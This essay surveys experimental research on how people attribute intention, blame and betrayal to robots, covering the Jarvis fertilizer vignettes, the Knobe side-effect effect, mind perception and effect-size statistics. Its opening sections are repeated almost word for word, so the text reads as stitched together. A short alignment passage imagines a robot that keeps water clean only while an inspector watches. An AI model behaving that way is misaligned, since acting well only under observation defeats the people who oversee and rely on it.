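# How people attribute intention, blame and betrayal to robots and chatbots

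## How researchers test what people mean when they blame a machine

Researchers in experimental philosophy and moral psychology study how people attribute intention, blame and betrayal to machines. They describe a robot, an AI system or a chatbot that has done some harm, ask ordinary people to judge it, and compare the answers with judgments of a human who did the same thing. They want to know which words people will apply to a machine, whether people mean them literally, and how this affects the blame assigned to the humans who built the machine or gave it orders. Stuart and Kneer (2021) warn in *Guilty Artificial Minds* that, in practice, blame may shift from owners, users and designers to the systems themselves.

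In one story that Stuart and Kneer wrote for their participants, a company leaves its potato fields to Jarvis, an artificially intelligent robot that can make its own decisions. Jarvis spreads a new fertilizer to raise the yield. The fertilizer pollutes the groundwater, the season is very dry, and many people nearby suffer serious harm to their health. A neighbour with a polluted well could say that Jarvis malfunctioned, that it caused the pollution, that it knew about the risk to the water and went ahead anyway, that it meant to do harm, or that it is to blame. If she had trusted Jarvis with her own fields for years, she might say that it betrayed her.

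"Betrayed" and "loyal" are agent-only predicates, words that seem to apply only to something that can act for reasons. A traitor had some reason to be loyal and acted against it, whereas a pump has no reasons. Saying that Jarvis "malfunctioned" or "caused" something implies much less about it, since a pump can malfunction and a storm can cause a flood.

"Blame" can mean naming a cause or holding someone morally responsible. Stuart and Kneer point out that people can blame lateness on a traffic jam, but nobody thinks the jam is blameworthy. Philosophers disagree about what the moral kind of blame is. Some take it to be a judgment that the wrongdoer deserves a bad moral grade, others a feeling such as resentment, and Miranda Fricker holds that its main purpose is to make the wrongdoer feel sorry. A potato robot seems a poor target for blame on any of these accounts. The philosopher Robert Sparrow,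 whom Stuart and Kneer quote, wrote that "we typically baulk at the idea" that an AI system could be morally responsible.

### The vignette experiment

Sparrow's "we" is a claim about people that researchers can test, and experimental philosophers test such claims. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, contrast this approach with the older habit, which Frank Jackson defended, of consulting one's own intuitions or trying a case out on one's students. Students who answer by a show of hands can see how others vote and may know what the lecturer hopes to hear, and the lecturer's own theory may affect the count. Experimenters use individual questionnaires, larger samples and statistics to reduce these influences.

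Researchers most often use vignette experiments, in which participants read short stories that differ in one detail and rate the person or machine in them. Experimenters can also vary several details at once. Stuart and Kneer varied who Jarvis was (a human employee, a subcontracting company or the robot), whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether anybody fell ill. This made twelve versions, and each participant read one chosen at random. Random assignment lets researchers draw conclusions about causes because people who dislike robots, or who farm, end up in every group in roughly equal numbers. Any difference between the groups' answers must then come from the changed details or from chance, and researchers can use statistics to limit how much they attribute to chance.

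In a between-subjects comparison, different people read different versions of the story. Researchers could instead show everyone both versions, but someone who reads the same story twice, once with a human and once with a robot, can guess what the study is about. They may then give the same answers to seem consistent, or different answers to seem helpful.

Changing one detail of a study can greatly change its results. Sytsma and colleagues describe an experiment in which Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe told 41 people about a universe where earlier events fix everything that happens. They asked one group in general terms whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible, and 86% said no. The other group read about Bill, who lives in that universe and burns down his house with his wife and children inside, and only 28% denied that he was fully responsible. A researcher who had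 asked only one of these questions would have reported confidently on what people think. People may also give incompatible answers when asked whether a robot can deserve blame and how much blame a particular robot deserves.

In another experiment covered in the survey by Sytsma and colleagues, Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe described a scenario involving only a machine, which short-circuits when a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch it and the red one is not. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants agreed more that the red wire caused the short circuit (a mean of 4.9) than that the black one did (2.7), though both were equally necessary. People don't think wires have motives, so when they describe a machine more harshly because something went against the rules, that alone is not evidence that they see the machine as an agent. The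 same point applies to Knobe's better-known side-effect effect, the finding that people call a foreseen side effect intentional far more often when it is bad than when it is good.

Most participants take part online for a small payment, and some do not read the text. Experimenters therefore include attention checks, questions that anyone who has read the text will get right. Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept 513 after excluding the 16% who failed the check or finished the main task in under 15 seconds. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, used four checks and excluded 12% of their participants, reducing the sample from 1,108 to 975.

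### Reading the numbers

Participants usually answer on a rating scale. Stuart and Kneer measured blame on a scale from 1 ("no blame at all") to 7 ("a lot of blame"). In an invented example, 100 people read about a delivery during which someone leaves a garden gate open and the dog runs into the road. Half read that a human courier left the gate open, and the other half read that a delivery robot did. The mean blame rating is 4.8 for the courier and 4.0 for the robot. In both groups the standard deviation, the typical distance of an answer from its group's mean, is 1.6.

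A mean of 4.0, the midpoint of a 7-point scale, can mean that most people half blame the robot or that they are sharply divided. If 25 people answer 1 and 25 answer 7, the mean is 4.0 even though no one chose the midpoint. Readers need the standard deviation, which would be about 3 in this example, alongside the mean to tell the two cases apart.

Cohen's *d* expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations:

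*d* = (4.8 − 4.0) / 1.6 = 0.5

Because *d* doesn't depend on the units of the scale, researchers can use it to compare a study that used a seven-point scale with one that used a hundred-point scale. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the usual labels (0.2 small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large) but warns against applying them rigidly. They are arbitrary, and a small effect on suicide rates, for example, would matter a great deal. He also recommends translating *d* into a probability. If *d* is 0.5 and we pick at random one person who read about the courier and one who read about the robot, the first person will have given more blame about 64% of the time, so the tendency is real but has many exceptions.

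Partial eta squared answers a slightly different question, namely how much of the variation in the answers goes with the detail that the experimenter changed:

partial η² = SS(effect) / (SS(effect) + SS(error))

SS is a sum of squared distances. In the invented case, each group's mean is 0.4 from the overall mean of 4.4, so the SS for the effect is 100 × 0.4² = 16. The SS for the scatter inside the groups is 98 × 1.6², or about 251. The result is 16/(16 + 251), or about 0.06, which means that about 6% of the variation is associated with whether the culprit was a robot. The usual labels are 0.01 for small, 0.06 for medium and 0.14 for large, but Lakens prefers that readers compare an effect with others in the same literature. The word "partial" matters when a study varies several details, because the formula leaves out the variation due to the other details.

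Studies also report a *p* value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the changed detail made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05; here it is about 0.01. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the detail made no difference. If the true gap were half a standard deviation, an experiment with two groups of 50 would fail to find a significant one about three times in ten. This matters because many papers on robots report that people judged the robot and the human alike. Stuart and Kneer had 513 participants, about 43 for each of the twelve versions, which is enough for comparisons that pool several versions but rather few for comparing any two.

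### Wrongness and blame

Wrongness is a judgment about an act, while blame is a judgment about whoever did it. A toddler who sets fire to the curtains, for example, has done something terrible but deserves almost no blame. Blame depends largely on what lawyers call *mens rea*, a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness that makes an act culpable. Stuart and Kneer cite an experiment by John Voiklis and colleagues in which participants explained their ratings of humans and robots. Participants justified judgments of wrongness by pointing to consequences and prohibitions, and judgments of blame by pointing to the agent's thoughts, intentions and capacity to choose.

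The distinction appears in the fertilizer study's results. Who Jarvis was made practically no difference to how wrong people found the act (partial eta squared 0.001) and a small difference to how much they blamed Jarvis (0.038). Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution made a large difference to both (0.189 and 0.219). "People judge robots like humans" therefore summarizes the answers on wrongness well and those on blame less well. Researchers who ask only whether the robot did wrong learn rather little about whether people treat it as a culprit.

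### Seeing a mind and talking as if there were one

If blame depends on states of mind, researchers need to know how much mind people see in a machine. Psychologists call this mind perception. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) established the main framework for studying it. The study collected 2,399 online surveys about thirteen characters, including a frog, a baby, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey asked people to compare all 78 possible pairs of characters on one question, such as which is more able to feel pain. The capacities formed two clusters that rose and fell together across the characters. Experience includes hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, while agency includes self-control, planning, memory, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience, and Kismet showed a weaker version of this pattern.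 According to Ladak and colleagues, people placed Kismet's agency between a chimpanzee's and a five-year-old's and its experience near that of the dead woman.

The two dimensions go with different moral judgments. When people judged which character more deserved punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience (1 would be a perfect match). When they judged which character it would be more painful to harm, their answers correlated 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Gray and colleagues conclude that people tie responsibility to agency and rights to experience, which would mean that people see a robot as able to do wrong but hardly able to be wronged.

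I would not rely on the exact structure, because these correlations are based on only thirteen characters, and experience alone accounted for 88% of the variation, compared with 8% for agency.

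## How researchers test what people mean when they blame a machine

Experimental philosophers and moral psychologists study how people attribute intention, blame and betrayal to machines. They describe a robot, AI system or chatbot that has done some harm, ask ordinary people to judge it, and compare the answers with judgments of a human who did the same thing. They want to know which words people apply to the machine, whether people mean them literally, and whether blaming the machine changes how people judge the humans who built it or gave it orders. Stuart and Kneer (2021) warn in *Guilty Artificial Minds* that blame may shift from owners, users and designers to the systems themselves.

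In one story that Stuart and Kneer wrote for their participants, a company leaves its potato fields to Jarvis, a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. Jarvis spreads a new fertilizer to raise the yield. The fertilizer pollutes the groundwater, the season is very dry, and many people in the area suffer serious harm to their health. A neighbour whose well was polluted could say that Jarvis malfunctioned or that it caused the pollution. She could also say that it knew about the risk to the water and went ahead anyway, that it meant to do harm, or that it is to blame. If she had trusted Jarvis with her own fields for years, she might say that it betrayed her.

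Saying that Jarvis "malfunctioned" or "caused" something implies very little about it, since a pump can malfunction and a storm can cause a flood. Saying that Jarvis "betrayed" someone implies that it had some reason to be loyal and acted against that reason, which a pump cannot do because it has no reasons. "Betrayed" and "loyal" are agent-only predicates, words that seem to apply only to something that can act for reasons.

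"Blame" can mean identifying the cause of something or holding someone morally at fault for it. Stuart and Kneer point out that one can blame lateness on a traffic jam, which only names the cause, but that it makes no sense to hold the jam blameworthy. Philosophers disagree about what moral blame is. Some take it to be a judgment that the wrongdoer deserves a bad moral grade, others take it to be a feeling such as resentment, and Miranda Fricker holds that its main purpose is to make the wrongdoer feel sorry. A potato robot seems a poor target for blame on any of these accounts. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, quoted by Stuart and Kneer, wrote that "we typically baulk at the idea" that an AI system could be morally responsible.

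### The vignette experiment

Sparrow's "we" is a claim about people that can be tested, and experimental philosophers test such claims. In *Experimental Philosophy*, Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) contrast this with the more informal approach, defended by Frank Jackson, of consulting one's own intuitions or trying a case out on one's students. Students who vote by a show of hands can see how others vote and may know what the lecturer hopes to hear, and the lecturer counts the votes with a theory in mind. Experimenters use individual questionnaires, more representative samples and statistics to reduce these influences.

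Researchers most often use vignette experiments, in which participants read short stories that differ in one detail and rate the person or machine in them. An experimenter can also vary several details at once. Stuart and Kneer varied who Jarvis was (a human employee, a subcontracting company or the robot), whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether anybody fell ill. Each participant was randomly assigned one of the twelve resulting versions. Random assignment allows researchers to draw conclusions about causes because it spreads people who dislike robots, or who farm, roughly equally across the groups. A difference between the groups' answers must then come from the detail that the experimenter changed or from chance, and statistical tests can estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

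In a between-subjects comparison, each person reads only one version of the story, with either a human or a robot in it. If everyone read both versions, they could guess what the study is about, and might give the same answers to seem consistent or different answers to seem helpful.

Changing how a question is worded can reverse the result. Sytsma and colleagues describe an experiment in which Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe told 41 people about a universe where earlier events fix everything that happens. They asked one group in general terms whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible, and 86% said no. The other group read about Bill, who lives in that universe and burns down his house with his wife and children inside, and only 28% denied that he was fully responsible. Researchers who had asked only one of these questions would have been confident that they knew what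 people think. People's answers to "can a robot deserve blame?" may also conflict with their answers to "how much blame does this robot deserve?"

Another experiment in the survey by Sytsma and colleagues used a scenario with no person in it. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe described a machine that short-circuits when a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, but the red one is not. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants agreed more that the red wire caused the short circuit (a mean of 4.9) than that the black one did (2.7), though both were necessary. Since people don't think wires have motives, describing a machine more harshly because something went against the rules isn't, on its own, evidence that they see the machine as an agent. The same caution applies to Knobe's better-known side-effect effect, the finding that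 people call a foreseen side effect intentional far more often when it is bad than when it is good.

Many participants take part online for a small payment, and some do not read the material. Experimenters therefore include attention checks, which are questions that anyone paying attention will get right. Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept 513 after removing those who failed the check or finished the main task in under 15 seconds. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) used four checks and kept 975 of 1,108 participants.

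### Reading the numbers

Participants usually answer on a rating scale. Stuart and Kneer measured blame on a scale from 1 ("no blame at all") to 7 ("a lot of blame"). An invented example illustrates what the resulting figures mean. A hundred people read about a courier who leaves a garden gate open, and the dog runs into the road. For 50 readers the courier is a human, and for the other 50 it is a delivery robot. The mean blame rating is 4.8 for the human and 4.0 for the robot. In both groups the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of an answer from its group's mean, is 1.6.

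A mean of 4.0, the midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale, may reflect people who half blame the robot or people who disagree sharply. If 25 people answer 1 and 25 answer 7, the mean is 4.0 even though nobody holds the middle view. The standard deviation would then be about 3, so readers need it alongside the mean to tell these cases apart.

Cohen's *d* expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations:

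*d* = (4.8 − 4.0) / 1.6 = 0.5

Researchers can compare *d* between a study that used a seven-point scale and one that used a hundred-point scale, because *d* doesn't depend on the scale's units. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the customary labels (0.2 small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large) but warns against applying them rigidly, since they are arbitrary and even a very small effect on suicide rates would matter a great deal. He also describes how to express *d* as a probability. If *d* is 0.5 and one picks a courier reader and a robot reader at random, the courier reader will have given more blame about 64% of the time, though in many pairs the robot reader will have given more.

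Partial eta squared measures how much of the variation in the answers goes with the detail that the experimenter changed:

partial η² = SS(effect) / (SS(effect) + SS(error))

SS stands for a sum of squared distances. In the invented example, each group's mean is 0.4 from the overall mean of 4.4, so the SS for the effect is 100 × 0.4² = 16. The SS within the groups is 98 × 1.6², or about 251. The result is 16/267, or 0.06, which means about 6% of the variation is associated with whether the culprit was a robot. The usual labels are 0.01 for small, 0.06 for medium and 0.14 for large, though Lakens prefers that readers compare an effect with others in the same literature. The word "partial" matters when a study varies several details, because the formula excludes variation due to the other details from the denominator.

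Studies also report a *p* value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the changed detail made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05; here it is about 0.01. A result that is not significant does not show that the detail made no difference. If the true gap were half a standard deviation, an experiment with two groups of 50 would fail to find a significant gap about three times in ten. Group size therefore matters when reading the several papers on robots that report that people judged the robot and the human alike. Stuart and Kneer had 513 participants, or about 43 for each of the twelve versions, which is enough for comparisons that pool several versions but rather few for comparing any two.

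### Wrongness and blame

Wrongness is a judgment about an act, while blame is a judgment about whoever did it. A toddler who sets fire to the curtains has done something terrible but deserves almost no blame, largely because the toddler lacks what lawyers call *mens rea*, a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness that makes an act culpable. Stuart and Kneer cite an experiment by John Voiklis and colleagues in which participants gave reasons for their judgments of humans and robots. Participants justified judgments of wrongness by pointing to consequences and prohibitions, and judgments of blame by pointing to the agent's thoughts, intentions and capacity to choose.

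In the fertilizer study, answers about wrongness and blame followed different patterns. Who Jarvis was made practically no difference to how wrong people found the act (partial eta squared 0.001) and a small difference to how much they blamed Jarvis (0.038). Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution made a large difference to both (0.189 for wrongness and 0.219 for blame). "People judge robots like humans" therefore describes the answers on wrongness well and the answers on blame less well. A researcher who asks only whether the robot did wrong learns rather little about whether people blame it.

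### Seeing a mind and talking as if there were one

If blame depends on states of mind, it matters how much mind people see in a machine. Psychologists call this mind perception, and *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) established the terms for studying it. The study collected 2,399 online surveys about thirteen characters, including a frog, a baby, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey asked one question, such as which of two characters is more able to feel pain, about all 78 possible pairs. Capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters formed two clusters: experience, which includes hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and agency, which includes self-control, planning, memory, communication and thought. God was rated high in agency and low in experience. According to Ladak and colleagues, Kismet was rated between a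 chimpanzee and a five-year-old in agency and about the same as a dead person in experience.

People's judgments of which character more deserved punishment for causing a death correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience (1 would be a perfect match), whereas their judgments of which one it would be more painful to harm correlated 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Gray and colleagues conclude that people tie responsibility to agency and rights to experience, which would mean that people see a robot as able to do wrong but hardly able to be wronged.

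The exact structure is less well established than its fame suggests. The correlations are based on only thirteen characters, and experience accounted for 88% of the variation, compared with 8% for agency. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, call it premature to conclude that people think of mental life as having these two core components. Comparing characters such as a frog and a baby shows how people tell those characters apart, but people may divide up mental life itself in some other way.

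Ladak and colleagues applied the scheme to fourteen real AI systems, with ratings from 0 to 100. Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored highest of the systems on agency at 39, against 94 for an adult human. ChatGPT's experience rating did not differ significantly from a rock's. On moral agency, however, Cicero came near the bottom of the AI systems, while a Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored 55, about the same as a chimpanzee. Perceived agency and experience together explained only about 11% of the variation in moral agency among the AI systems. The researchers suggest that the kind and severity of harm a system could do also matter. Their measure of moral agency averages a question about wrongness with one about responsibility, so unlike the fertilizer study, it does not separate the two judgments.

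People can talk as if a machine had a mind without believing that it has one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do, which Stuart and Kneer illustrate with a car. From the physical stance, one reasons about petrol burning in the cylinders. From the design stance, one reasons that the pedal pulls a wire, which opens a valve, which lets more air into the engine. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as if it had beliefs and desires, as when one says that a self-driving car has its indicator on because it "wants" to change lanes. This is less accurate but much quicker. It also commits the speaker to very little, since, as Theriault and Young (2014) note, people can say that a clock or a car has "a mind of its own" while understanding that real mental states might require a brain. A rating of 7, for full agreement that the robot knew,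 therefore doesn't show whether the participant is attributing a mind to it or using a convenient shorthand.

### What this has to do with alignment

People who work on AI safety use the words "aligned" and "misaligned" in two ways. On a behavioural definition, a system is aligned if it does what it should. A motivational definition requires that it aims at the right things. Suppose Jarvis had kept the water clean only while an inspector stood in the field. Until the inspector left, it would have been aligned on the behavioural definition but not on the motivational one. Misalignment also differs from misuse, which is harm that a user directs an AI to do. Misalignment is harm that comes from what the AI itself selects or pursues. If the company had ordered the robot to poison a rival's well, that would have been misuse. The fertilizer case looks like misalignment, although the company contributed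 to the robot's choice by asking for potatoes and never mentioning water.

Surveys can show what people infer from words like "aims", "tries" and "intends", though they can't settle what a robot was aiming at. These words were ordinary before they were technical, so someone who hears that a system is misaligned will probably interpret the term using what she normally infers from them. If people say "intended" more readily when the outcome is bad, an observer may conclude that a system had bad aims partly because the accident was bad. How far people reserve "betrayed" for agents also gives some indication of whether they hear talk of a machine's motives as a figure of speech.

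### Standing limits of the method

Participants judge a fictional machine such as Jarvis from a few sentences, and those sentences often give the answer. Half of the versions that Stuart and Kneer used state outright that Jarvis knows about the pollution, so agreement that it knew partly reflects reading comprehension. Real contact with a machine could also change the ratings. Ladak and colleagues report that in a study by Jacobs and colleagues, people credited ChatGPT with more agency and more experience after seeing its replies to three short prompts. Participants in studies from before about 2023 had never talked to a capable chatbot, and their answers may be based more on films than on firsthand use.

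The samples come mostly from the United States and Britain. Ladak and colleagues matched theirs to the American population by age, sex and ethnicity, which is better than most, but still list the restriction to one country as a limitation. People in other cultures may understand "blame" and "betray" differently, as some evidence suggests they do with names. Sytsma and colleagues describe a study that gave students in New Jersey and Hong Kong a puzzle about whom a speaker refers to when he says "Gödel". It found that 56.5% of the Western participants gave one of the two standard answers, compared with 31.5% of the East Asian participants. The groups were small (31 and 41 people) and direct replications gave mixed results, though the difference returned when researchers made the question clearer.

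The answer options also limit what participants can say. A scale from "no blame at all" to "a lot of blame" doesn't let them answer "that question makes no sense" or "ask the company". Stuart and Kneer cite experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which some 60 to 70% of participants felt comfortable blaming an artificial agent, which leaves a large minority who did not. Ladak and colleagues concede that their questions cannot fully separate judgments about an AI from judgments about its owners or developers. One remedy is to study what people write unprompted. Experimental philosophers increasingly use corpus analysis, the systematic study of collected texts. The complaints that users of the companion chatbot Replika posted about changes to it are an example of suitable texts. Such texts show which words people use, but without random assignment, causes are harder to establish.

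## Whether a robot's side effects are judged intentional

Jarvis, the potato robot, spread fertilizer to raise the yield, and the polluted wells were a side effect. Knobe's *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations* defines a side effect as an outcome that the agent knows her behaviour will cause but isn't acting in order to cause. Alfred Mele held that no one can cause a side effect intentionally, while Michael Bratman allowed that people sometimes do. Knobe and the psychologist Bertram Malle had concluded in 1997 that ordinary people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to produce it. By 2003 Knobe thought this conclusion too hasty, because he had found that people's judgements depend on whether the effect is good or bad.

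### The chairman experiment

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company's board that a new program will increase profits and will also harm the environment (in one version) or help it (in the other). The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environmental effect and just wants as much profit as he can make. The company starts the program, and the predicted effect follows. Participants rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, from 0 to 6, and said whether he had intentionally harmed (or helped) the environment.

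In the harm version of Knobe's story, 82% of participants said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while in the help version 23% said that he had helped it intentionally. Each group had 39 people, according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that re-runs classic experiments with simulated participants. Each percentage therefore has a margin of error of about 12 or 13 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 59-point gap. The two versions also differ in a second word, although Knobe describes them as identical except for "harm" or "help". The vice-president says that the program will raise profits "but" harm the environment, or "and" help it, so the harm version also marks the effect as a drawback.

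To check that the result wasn't limited to companies and pollution, Knobe gave 42 other people a story about a lieutenant who wants to take a hill and says he doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. In one version, his order sends them into the enemy's line of fire, and some die. In the other, it takes them out of the line of fire and saves them. 77% said he had intentionally put the soldiers in danger, and 30% said he had intentionally taken them out of it.

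People answer differently even though the chairman seems to have the same state of mind in both stories. He foresees the effect and is indifferent to it. If "intentionally" described only his state of mind, people should give the same answer for both.

### A random sample of Germans

Knobe questioned people in a Manhattan park, a poor sample for claims about how people in general talk. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, gave a slightly shortened German version of the chairman story to 2,295 people drawn at random for a long-running national household survey. They found a larger gap than Knobe did: 90.5% said "intentionally" (*absichtlich*) in the harm version and 7.5% in the help version, a difference of 82.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 80.6 to 85.2). The correlation between the version people read and their answer works out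 at about 0.83, which is very large by the standards of psychology, compared with 0.59 in Knobe's first experiment.

The comparison with earlier studies is less clear than those figures suggest. Earlier samples were often so small that about half of their confidence intervals overlap with the German one, and the studies also differ in country, language and date. The German result still removes any serious doubt that the effect exists for a human chairman, at least when researchers ask the question in this form.

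The gap between the harm and help versions varied by group. With other characteristics held constant, first-generation immigrants were 9.6 points less likely than native Germans to say "intentionally" in the harm version and 10.7 points more likely in the help version, so their gap was about 20 points narrower. The gap was also narrower among parents of children under nine (by 13 points) and members of religious communities (by 7 points). It was about 11 points wider among managers than non-managers. It was also 5 points wider among women than men, but that difference was significant only at a looser threshold than the conventional one. Personality traits such as extraversion made no detectable difference.

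The statistical model estimates that 71% of religiously affiliated male immigrants with young children would judge a harmful side effect intentional and 43% a helpful one. For native German women in management without a religious affiliation, the estimates are 97% and 1%. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues warn that their sample is too small for firm claims about such a narrow group. They also examined more than fifteen characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

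They conclude from this variation that "one true explanation almost certainly does not exist". That seems too strong, because the same cause can produce effects of different sizes. If people call a harmful side effect intentional because it breaks a norm, for instance, the size of the effect should vary between groups that care about the norm to different degrees. The researchers themselves suggest that immigrants may hold different moral norms or understand the German wording differently.

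### What the rival explanations imply for a machine

In 2003, Knobe suggested that readiness to blame the chairman may make people readier to say he did harm "intentionally", whereas one would expect them to judge his intention first and then decide how much to blame him. Across Knobe's two experiments, the mean blame rating was 4.8 and the mean praise rating only 1.4, and people who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53). Some philosophers regard this influence of blame as a distortion of judgment, but Knobe came to think that moral evaluation is part of how people ordinarily use the concept of intentional action.

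The German data fit the proposal only in part. In the harm version, people who said "intentionally" gave a mean blame rating of 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 6, and people who said "not intentionally" gave 3.7. But the same difference would appear if people blamed the chairman more because they thought he had meant the harm. Two other results are harder to explain if blame drives the judgment of intention. Managers called the harm intentional more often than other people did but didn't blame the chairman significantly more, and first-generation immigrants were more likely to call the help intentional but no more likely to praise it.

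Oda (2023), in *Is the Knobe Effect due to Error Management?*, tested the idea that people over-attribute intention because overlooking a real hostile intention can be harmful. If so, worse outcomes should lead to more attributions. Using the lieutenant story, Oda again found the side-effect effect, with attributions depending on whether the outcome the lieutenant knew about was good or bad. But making the consequences more severe did not increase the effect. Worse outcomes would normally attract more blame too, so the result also counts somewhat against the blame explanation.

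If the blame explanation is right, people should judge a robot's harmful side effects as more intentional than its helpful ones only to the extent that they are willing to blame the robot. Someone who thinks it absurd to blame a machine should call its harmful and helpful side effects equally unintentional.

Dean Pettit and Knobe later proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on blame, in which people compare an agent's attitude with the one they expect by default. A twenty-minute wait seems long at a coffee counter but short in an emergency department because people expect to wait longer there. Similarly, people expect a decent person to be somewhat against harming the environment and somewhat in favour of helping it. Compared with that expectation, an indifferent chairman seems too willing to cause harm and not keen enough to help.

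This explanation fits the breadth of the effect. McGuire (2014), in *Three Ambiguities in the Knobe Effect*, notes that Pettit and Knobe also found the asymmetry with "decide", "desire", "in favor of" and "advocating", so an explanation of the word "intentionally" alone would be too narrow. For robots, the prediction depends on what attitude to the environment people expect a robot to have. If they expect none, its indifference is normal, and there should be no gap between harm and help. If a robot seems enough like a person for people to expect decency from it, the gap should return. Researchers who adapt the story also have to decide what to do with the chairman's speech, because a participant may take a robot's "I don't care at all" as expressing an attitude or as a sentence that somebody programmed.

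Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo argue, as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarizes their view, that people respond to whether behaviour conforms to a norm, which need not be a moral one. An agent who knowingly breaks a norm reveals something about his priorities, whereas one who follows it reveals very little, since most people would do the same. An experiment by Knobe that McGuire describes suggests that the effect extends beyond morality. A film executive adopts a policy for profit, knowing that it will make the studio's movies artistically worse or better. Of those who read that the movies got worse, 54% said that he had made them worse intentionally. Of those who read that they got better, 18% said that he had made them better intentionally. The gap is smaller than in the chairman story, but it appears even though making bad films is not a serious moral wrong.

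If the norm explanation is right, a robot's appearance should matter little. People would need to believe that the robot knew about the harm and that the norm applied to it. A story can easily meet the first condition, since Stuart and Kneer's participants credited the robot with about as much knowledge as the humans. If both conditions hold, people should show the effect when judging a machine that knowingly pollutes a river, whether it has a face or is a metal box.

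The effect could also come from how the question is asked. In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, Guglielmo and Malle (2010) let participants choose among several descriptions of what the agent had done, and people rarely called a bad side effect intentional. They distinguished between causing it "knowingly" and causing it "intentionally", even when the act was immoral. Participants in the chairman experiment could only answer "yes" or "no". Someone who wanted to say "he knew perfectly well what he was doing" may have said "yes" because "no" sounded like an excuse. If so, the German survey's results are precise, but they reflect how people answer a question with too few options.

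McGuire raises a different doubt, that people may use "intentionally" this way only when considering hypothetical cases. Either artefact could also affect judgments about machines. Saying that a robot did not "intentionally" pollute a river may also sound like excusing the robot, if participants think there is something to excuse.

### One effect for the android, none for the humanoid

In *You Did That on Purpose!*, Kegel and Ghanem (2024) tested the side-effect effect with a human, a humanoid robot and an android. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with a head and arms, but is plainly a machine. An android looks much more like a real person. They found the effect for the human and the android, but not for the humanoid. They suggest that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like.

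Kegel and Ghanem also ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another by way of a third. For example, if a bad side effect makes people blame the robot more, and people who blame it more also call the effect more intentional, then blame may explain part of the outcome's influence on judgments of intention. For the android, none of the existing explanations the researchers tested accounted for the effect of good and bad outcomes on those judgments.

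This is weaker evidence against those explanations than it may seem, because mediation analyses need many participants and good measures of the supposed cause. A weak measure of blame or of expected attitudes can hide a real influence. Still, the evidence supports the claim that people judge the android as they judge a human, but not that they do so for the same reasons.

The step from these results to human likeness needs more care. Finding an effect for the android and no significant effect for the humanoid doesn't establish a difference between the two robots. Suppose that 50 people read each version of each story and rate intention on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 2. The gap between harm and help is 0.9 for the android and 0.6 for the humanoid. Then:

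android: 0.9 / 0.40 = 2.25, *p* ≈ 0.03

humanoid: 0.6 / 0.40 = 1.50, *p* ≈ 0.14

difference between the gaps: 0.3 / 0.57 = 0.53, *p* ≈ 0.60

In each line, the second number is the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance from one sample to another. The data provide almost no evidence that people treat the two robots differently, even though the android's result passes the conventional threshold for statistical significance and the humanoid's misses it. Researchers need to test the interaction, which means testing directly whether the gap between harm and help depends on the kind of agent.

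Kegel and Ghanem's abstract reports whether the effect appeared for each agent, but gives no test of the difference between the two robots. It also omits the sample size, question wording and mean ratings, so a reader can't judge how large that difference was. The findings therefore suggest that human likeness produces the effect, but don't establish it. If it does, people who define misalignment by what a system intends could judge the same robot differently after a change to its casing.

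Even a significant difference between the robots would not establish its cause, because an android looks more like a person than a humanoid does and can also look creepy. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* describes research led by Michael Laakasuo in which people judged the same moral decision made by different agents. They considered it less ethically sound when a human-like robot made it than when a human or a traditional-looking robot did. If human likeness only brought judgments of a robot closer to judgments of a person, ratings of the human-like robots would have fallen between those of the other two. Laakasuo connects the result with the uncanny valley, the unease that people feel at things that look almost human. An android's harmful side effect might therefore seem more intentional because people find the android disturbing.

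That study was about approval of a decision, so it only shows that the alternative is plausible. Researchers could separate resemblance from creepiness by using several androids that differ in how unsettling people find them. They would also want more than one robot of each kind, since a result from a single android could be due to something peculiar to that android.

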